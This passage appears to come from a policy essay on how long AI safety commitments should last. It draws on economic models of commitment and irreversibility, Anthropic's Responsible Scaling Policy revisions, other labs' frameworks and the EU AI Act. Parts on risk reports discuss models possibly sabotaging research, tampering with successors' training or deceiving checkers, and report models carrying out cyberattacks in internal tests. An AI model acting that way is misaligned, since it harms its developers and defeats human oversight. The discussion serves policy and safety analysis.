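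The same thing can happen with an AI safety rule. Suppose a law passed in 2027 bars the release of certain models from 2029 unless the developer has a containment system, which takes two years and $100 million to build. A developer without one would lose $150 million if the authority enforced the law, so the system is worth building only if the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is above two thirds. If the law also sets a review for 2028, and developers think there is an even chance that the review will soften the rule, none of them builds the system. In 2029 the authority can then either hold back useful models from every developer at once or waive the rule, and a waiver will look reasonable.

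A rule can also discourage investment even if nobody expects it to be relaxed. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that investment is especially sensitive to risk when companies cannot recover what they spend and are free to wait, so a government that wants investment needs stable and credible policy. This can affect more than safety spending. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

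Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules simple, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and slow to change except in an emergency. One of their suggestions was a deliberate revision lag, in which Congress would legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. In the cost model, with a change every four years and h = 8, a two-year delay would cost 4 a year. The delay is justified only if the investment it secures is worth more than that, which may be the case for containment systems and secure data centers but hardly for the format of an incident report.

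A firm rule can still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different circumstances, as long as policymakers set out the responses in advance. An if-then commitment can therefore change what it requires without giving companies a reason to doubt it. The danger comes from a review with an open agenda, which could remove any duty.

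### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The other omission concerns irreversible harms. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to develop a piece of wilderness whose future value was uncertain. Because development can be postponed but not undone, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this as the gain in expected value from delaying the decision and learning more before making it.

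In an invented example, a company can publish a model's weights now or wait a year, and it can never recall them once they are public. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, a harmless model brings another 20, while a dangerous one does 60 in harm. The company estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and a year of testing would show whether it is.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
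|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 30 | −50 | 14 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if harmless | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible after a year | 30 | 10 | 26 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing. But if waiting is also an option, it is better than publishing now by 2, because it gives up a benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12. If the publication could be recalled, publishing now would easily be the best choice.

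Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something. If it learned nothing from the year of testing and published anyway, the expected value would be 4. If the tests raised no false alarms, they would have to catch more than five in six dangerous models for waiting to beat immediate publication. A moratorium without a research program may therefore be a poor choice, even when the harm it postpones is permanent.

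It is less clear how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD found few estimates. In one, Bulte and colleagues found that the value of waiting justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

Rules can be hard to reverse, as harm can, so the risk of irreversible harm does not always favor regulating early. A power station cannot recover what it spent on scrubbers, and an AI developer cannot recover what it spent rebuilding a data center to meet a security standard. Agencies and compliance departments also have an interest in keeping a rule once it exists. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does, and in the opposite direction, towards less protection.

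*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one calculation. In it, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant that lingers in the environment. Each accumulated ton does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30. A conventional calculation gives the policy a net benefit of $0.5 billion. The table compares adopting the policy now with waiting ten years to learn the damage.

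| Case | Cost of acting now instead of waiting | Benefit of acting now instead of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollutant disappears each year; the policy's cost is entirely sunk | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% disappears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| 2% disappears, but 90% of the policy's cost is recoverable | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |

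The case for acting now is stronger when the damage is more lasting or the policy is easier to reverse. If legislators hesitate over a safety law because they might be wrong, making it easier to reverse can justify passing it sooner. A small improvement in reversibility does not help, though. In Pindyck's example, the option to reverse has no value until more than 62.5% of the cost is recoverable.

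Pindyck's finding that wider uncertainty favors waiting may not apply to AI. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 but keeps the average at $20, waiting becomes more attractive because the policy might now turn out to be completely unnecessary. The worse bad case has no effect because the damage builds up slowly enough for society to act after ten years if the news is bad. A loss of control over AI, or a pandemic made with its help, might leave society no chance to act after the waiting period.

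Fast progress can also strengthen the case for waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies deciding when to adopt AI, and shows that expecting a better model later can make full deployment today less attractive, even as it makes AI more attractive overall. The effect is greatest when the installed system is hard to take apart and a small pilot would teach skills that carry over to the later model. Committing now can still be better if full deployment teaches much more than a pilot. An agency deciding whether to build a large testing program around today's models faces a similar choice, although the paper does not study regulators, and it too can start with a pilot.

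### Economic models of when to regulate AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic model that applies these ideas directly to AI. In the model, each sector of an economy uses an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster times the chance of being unable to switch back times the damage that would follow.

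Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous, so gradual adoption is best. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%. The example also assumes that in a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

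Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because it increases the damage from a disaster and makes a short delay matter less, since so much of the benefit lies far in the future. This result requires damages larger than the technology's benefits. If damages are small, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although any chance of large damages lengthens the delay again. The figures of 40 and 60 years don't show how long an AI law should last, because they follow largely from the assumed 20-year wait for a disaster and describe the spread of a technology through an economy, not the training of frontier models. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

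The model is more useful for deciding how a restriction should change over time. Companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm, and a tax on its use can correct this. The tax should fall as years pass without a disaster, but rise as the technology grows more capable. It eventually falls to zero only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves. Otherwise it keeps rising, and an expiry date set in the hope that time would bring reassurance would remove the restriction when it mattered most. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where a separate tax for each sector is impractical, the government can still improve outcomes by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a chosen date.

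Much of this depends on assuming that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2025) drops that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If harms are discovered only through use, delaying adoption also delays learning about them. This generally favors faster adoption, even more so if adoption is reversible. Both positions can be right about different harms. Teachers will find out what chatbots do to homework only after students have them, while a laboratory can test whether a model helps with a pathogen before anyone outside has access to it. Someone choosing a start date should ask which of these cases the harm resembles.

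Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) look for a middle course in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator either allows a system's immediate release or requires a trial in a restricted setting, called a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model, this approach achieves the best possible outcome and a tax does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

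*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers both learning through use and learning through the passage of time. It recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The paper assumes that the company may know more than the regulator, that it cares less than society about the harms or gains more from success, and that it cannot scale back down. It proves that the right cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. The intuition is that a company keener than society to expand will stay below the cap only if it has a reason to hold back, and society would share that reason.

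The cap also avoids the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. At each date it is the best choice given the evidence so far, so the regulator is never tempted to break a promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no other rule with the same guarantee has this property. This seems to be a strong argument for short horizons with frequent revision, but it does not address the worry about investment. In the main model, the company decides only how fast to scale. In an extension, the technology can become safer, but how much safer depends on time and scale, not on what the company spends. A developer deciding whether to build a containment system two years ahead still needs to know what the cap will require.

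*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the model of AI development closest to current policy proposals. In it, a regulator could make two promises together: to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to reach each stage of AI development by a deadline so that a rival does not overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

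Gan takes most of the numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At full speed, development from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The limit allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. Without protection, the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months, even with all of a laboratory's computing power. If the true productivity is below 57% of that assumption (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the delay limit and the danger ceiling.

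One policy that comes close to this minimum puts all computing power into safety research first and then repeats the original development path. In the model, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. A version of this policy needs safety research to be about a fifth more productive than the bare minimum. At that level, it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as originally assumed, a pause of 7.5 months is enough and the loss is 4.1%.

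The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Safety research may be more productive later, when better models can help with it and its results have less time to go out of date. But a later pause leaves the earlier models unprotected, and it cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. Gan also compares the ceiling with rules that fix how much computing power goes to safety research. Those rules make the dates of development predictable, but the danger then depends on how well the research goes. A ceiling keeps the danger within a limit, so disappointing research delays development instead.

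## Committing to the next model generation

Gan's ceiling fixes the level of danger and allows each new model to be delayed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety policy published by any company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company specified those measures for the next level of capability but left them mostly undefined for later levels.

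A policy like this covers one step of capability, so how long it lasts depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's first step took 20 months.

### How a policy commits one level ahead

The method is a chain of if-then commitments. In the RSP's original form it had five steps.

1. The developer names a capability that would make its present safeguards inadequate. One example is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people who have only basic technical training.
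2. It writes down the safeguards that a model with this capability would need. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its models in 2023 were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 came next.
3. It tests its models often enough that none can pass the threshold unnoticed between two tests.
4. Once it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, it puts the new safeguards in place or holds the model back.
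5. Before it reaches the new level, it defines the one after.

Unless a safety policy commits the developer to defining the next level in advance, the developer can meet every requirement it has written and still have no plan for the next model it trains.

The testing schedule has to match the pace of progress. Under version 1.0, Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or after three months of other improvements if that came sooner. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed would need six times the effective compute to reach the threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the buffer lasts about eight months. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, the buffer lasts five and a half months. A three-month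 interval is short enough at either rate. A six-month interval is too long at the faster rate, although the fourfold rule would require a test after about four months anyway.

### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes since 2023. These are the ones that matter most for the horizon.

| Version | Effective date | Change |
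|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3; later levels to follow; tests at least every three months |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Test interval of six months; no fixed buffer; a general case that a model is far from the threshold, in place of preset tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
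| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more pause commitment; a public roadmap; risk reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; new threshold for novel weapons; more powers for Anthropic's trustees over outside review |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; risk reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

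Anthropic doubled the test interval because the three-month rule made its teams test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that its last tests under that rule finished three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In the previous section's cost model, the best interval doubles only if a review costs four times as much relative to the harm of waiting. A thorough test may well cost four times as much as a hurried one. But in the same update Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer, which would have shown whether the new interval was short enough, because its tests could not measure such a margin with confidence.

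The March 2025 change drew less attention but probably mattered more. Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. This is true, since a model may be close to one dangerous capability and far from another. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a much weaker duty than writing down what the next safeguards must be, and the company made the switch about two months before it reached ASL-3.

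Anthropic's revision lag is now very short. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. When readers of version 3.0 pointed out that a "doubling" of progress could mean two different things, the company fixed the wording in just over five weeks, faster than most legislatures could. The drawback is that the company bound by the policy also controls it, and nobody outside its own governance can refuse a change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

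### What the near commitment achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 after deciding that it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model was below the weapons threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content.

Karnofsky, whose primer set out the general form of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something much like the RSP. The reason is mostly organizational. Guarding a model against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around its restrictions, requires engineers to build classifiers into live products, sales staff to deal with customers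 whose harmless requests get blocked, and partner companies to run the same checks. All of these people have other priorities, but a written requirement that had to be met before a release gave them a shared one.

Karnofsky is less sure that the effort was worthwhile. On security, he thinks the RSP drew too much attention to the theft of model weights and perhaps too little to routine improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. These doubts are more credible because they run against his own interest.

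Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet in the month it came due. Under Version 2.2, the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic did not yet have to meet the standard.

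A detailed requirement also did not ensure that the safeguard worked. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The commitment was in force throughout those eleven months.

Other companies copied the approach quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months, and by March 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require such policies. Competitors evidently found it easy to accept a commitment that extended only one level ahead, though their adopting it does not show that it works.

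### A trial slower than the models

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it turned out to be unclear. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. It could not argue that the risk was high either, because passing a quiz does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

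Stronger evidence comes from trials in a working laboratory, which can measure what people accomplish with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large randomized trial of this kind. The results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

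The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model does not help novices, because that finding applies only to a model the developer has already replaced. If the trial finds that the model does help, the result remains useful, because stronger successors almost certainly help at least as much. A slow trial can therefore support adding safeguards but is a poor basis for leaving them off.

When safeguards take effect then depends largely on whether the rule requires proof of danger or proof of safety. If the RSP had required safeguards only after proof of danger, Anthropic would still have been waiting for that proof in 2026. The RSP instead required them once the company could no longer show that a model was safe, so ASL-3 took effect without the trial. The burden of the extra protection was bearable. At the next level, the same rule would have required safeguards that Anthropic did not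 know how to build, on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to build them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic gave this problem as one reason for version 3.0, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher levels that no company could meet alone. The research organization RAND has described a security standard, SL5, that would stop the most capable state attackers, but considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

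Anthropic divided the policy into what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. The two parts differ most on automated research, meaning AI that can replace Anthropic's research staff at comparable cost or double the pace of AI progress. For AI this capable, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers, roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically and report on the results.

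Anthropic now publishes its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, and the company grades itself on them. By April 2026 it had met two. One was to launch the security research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. This is a sensible use of a short horizon, because it set the later goals after learning from the earlier ones. It also started with an easy goal, since launching a project is much easier than finishing it.

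Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, assessing the danger from all of its public models and the most capable ones it uses internally. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. It is also required when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, though that review may stay private. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

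Anthropic still has a conditional duty to slow down, set out in an appendix. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the leading developers can make such an argument, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not keep up to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

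The rewrite also changed which dangers the policy covered. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, keeping only the more distant one, and dropped the requirement to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model crossed AI R&D-4. However, it had already published a report on sabotage risk from the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, and its risk reports include some of what that explanation would have covered.

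The other case is cyberattacks, which earlier versions of the RSP listed as a danger under active assessment, without specific safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the reference. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities on its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists delaying Mythos among the company's costly choices for safety. None of the RSP's thresholds called for that delay, so within about two months of rewriting the policy, the company was using its own discretion to handle a risk the policy didn't cover.

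The remaining threshold, "double the rate of progress", means that if effective compute would normally rise ninefold in a year, it rises 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July to say that the threshold is not crossed if AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the next level is this hard to define when models are approaching it, Anthropic could hardly have defined it well in 2023.

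### The argument over the pause commitment

Karnofsky denies that a unilateral pause was ever a main purpose of these policies. He wanted them to put pressure on companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. A promise can serve those purposes without being unbreakable, as long as falling short would embarrass the company. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals were pressing ahead dangerously, and Anthropic's policy contained one. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think the promise was firmer than it was, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

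By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and most people understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky's main argument is that he saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. He thought one company halting alone would achieve little while others continued and the evidence of danger remained ambiguous.

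The distant ASL-4 requirement also failed to make people prepare. Staff had a clear target for ASL-3 and worked urgently towards it, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Teams could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Worse, in Karnofsky's view, it distorted the company's assessment of risk. An if-then commitment depends on an honest judgment of whether its condition has been met, but when meeting the condition would stop the business, the people judging have a strong reason to find that the model is just below the threshold. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic had this incentive. One remedy is to remove the consequence, and another is to let someone else make the judgment. Version 3.4 takes only a small step towards the second. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review at any time,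 but otherwise Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory.

Critics of the rewrite point out that a promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until a pause is needed, so a company that withdraws the promise when it becomes hard to keep was never constrained by it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an October 2026 exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed version 3.0 among the signs that Anthropic was abandoning its principles. Calvin said that the company had given up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

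Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example fits the critics' complaint well. A company that decides about a pause only once it has a valuable model is in the same position as the government once the houses are built. It will nearly always find reasons to continue, and they may be good ones. Anyone who expected the pause, such as a legislator who thought voluntary promises made a law less urgent, will have planned around a pause that was never likely.

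Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return, which was the option they preferred. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so they thought the loss was smaller than it looked, but they still expected dropping the commitment to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

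They thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. These suggestions seem better than restoring the old pause commitment, because Anthropic could keep them without giving up much, even in a race.

Karnofsky's comparison of ASL-3 with ASL-4 is the best evidence available on how distance in time affects a commitment, but it does not isolate that effect. ASL-4 was not only distant but also undefined, so nobody could work urgently towards it, and Anthropic had released itself from its promise to define it. The comparison shows that a vague and distant requirement achieves little, but not whether a clear one would have done better or whether Anthropic could have written one.

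Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents with misaligned models, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Anthropic did this, and delayed Mythos, with no general pause commitment in force. Companies can evidently slow down by choice, so events since the rewrite do not settle the matter in the critics' favor either. But governments and competitors cannot plan around a slowdown that depends on the company's judgment at the time, and the company may not slow down when commercial pressure is greater.

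### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the horizon

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level.

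OpenAI also defined the near level and left the far one open, but it committed by default to halt further development until it had specified the far level's safeguards. This is better than Anthropic's approach because a delay in specifying them would hold up the developer's own work. The default still depends on the company's willingness to keep it. OpenAI, too, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

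The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. For models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor, it leaves safeguards to future research. Its tests include alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's former sixfold buffer, but DeepMind doesn't claim to know the margin as precisely.

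The companies differ more on when they review. Anthropic publishes its overall assessment on a regular schedule, with extra analyses for big jumps in capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their assessments more closely to individual models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it would require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviews at each stage cannot go out of date between models, but they may miss dangers that grow while the model stays the same, for instance as staff give it access to more systems. Scheduled reviews catch those dangers but can fall behind the models, so a developer has good reason to use both.

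### A safety argument that expires with the next model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how quickly commitments tied to calendar dates can become outdated. One danger it assesses is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model that staff rely on heavily might sabotage their work, for example by tampering with the training of its successors. The RSP allows the argument against this danger to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, while the risk is merely plausible. The first claim in the report's argument is about such a limitation. It is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do harm without anyone noticing.

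METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

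The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. An evaluator with more access might have found stronger or weaker evidence for the safeguards.

How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because staff check every change it makes to important code, the next model may be safe for the same reason, provided the checks are good enough. But a more capable successor may not be safe if the current model is safe because it cannot deceive the people checking its work. Anthropic says one limitation of its own argument is that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

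The report, which Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after 15 July. Under the RSP's schedule, the next full report need not appear until mid-February 2027, when the July assessment will be seven months old. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks that models can complete roughly triples in seven months. Task length is not the same as skill at deception, so this is only a rough guide to the pace, but a claim about what models cannot do needs a margin of more than threefold to hold until the next report.

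The extra analyses between reports should shorten this gap. But they depend on Anthropic's own judgment that a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than those it has already assessed, and this is getting harder to judge. Models now score near the maximum on its best task-based tests for automated research, so the tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. In August Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but said it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

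Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, less than six months later. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to incidents in which three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

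Cotra doubts that anyone can yet confidently bound the risk even over a period of months. If that is right, stating clearly which models a safety argument covers would help more than reporting more often. Anthropic specified this coverage in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the report's conclusion extends to future models only within a specified scope. A developer can define such a scope by capability, so that the argument no longer applies when a new model can do something the old ones could not. The developer then has to make a new argument before relying on that model, regardless of when the next report is due.

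## Committing several years ahead: how past AI pledges and laws aged

A developer can write a new safety argument in a few months, so each argument can expire when the next model arrives. Other protections, such as technical standards, take far longer to prepare. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, and the first of them took legal effect in October 2026. A commitment covering only the next model would have given nobody a reason to start writing them.

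### The case for committing early

Governments and companies accept restrictions more easily before they have much to lose from them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly France changed its position. In 2022 the French government proposed extending the EU's draft AI law to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, ChatGPT had set off an investment boom, and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the law could kill the company. If France had already been bound by 2022, its reversal would have mattered much less.

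Some work also has to begin years before anyone needs the result. Kraus points out that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that nobody has a reliable way to check whether a major AI power is keeping its promises. Countries with different interests may need years to agree on an agency or a method of verification, and they will not have that time if they wait until the danger is obvious. Technical standards and security against state-backed attackers also need an early start. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports long horizons too, since companies invest early only in meeting requirements they expect to last.

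Short pledges can expire without being replaced. In February 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to limit AI's risks to that year's elections. The accord expired at the end of 2024, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next conference.

Kraus also gives a good reason to wait. A law that requires one round of tests before release suits models that stop learning once released. If future systems keep improving in use, the test results will soon be out of date.

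Five well-known documents from 2019 to 2023, all meant to last for years, offer a rough test of these arguments. The useful questions about each are what it assumed, which assumption failed first and how soon, and what was left afterwards.

### The EU AI Act and the models it left out

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, so software that screens job applicants would be subject to strict requirements and a spam filter to none. This works if each system has a recognizable use. A large language model has thousands, and the proposal contained little about its developer, however capable the model was.

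Critics found this gap within four months. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit where he works, and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the legislative body representing member governments), suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates its agreed position to 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position already included some duties for general-purpose systems. Parliament added stricter, tiered duties in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December.

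The EU nearly decided against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the rules as one of the most controversial points in the talks, which ended with a 36-hour session, and write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the legislators. Uuk, who helped shape the rules, replies that ChatGPT's popularity only made a known problem impossible to ignore. The dates support Uuk, but the gap still took years to close. Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, four years after the consultation, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

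Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, draws a harsher lesson in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*. He thinks general-purpose models made the original approach collapse, and that a "future-proof" law is an illusion because technology can break any design, however broad. "Collapse" is too strong, since the categories based on use remain alongside the new chapter. But the EU was also lucky that legislators had not yet finished the law and could still add that chapter. If they had passed the law in the summer of 2022, they would have needed a second one to correct it, and would have had to negotiate it after France had changed its mind.

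### Standards and authorities that were not ready

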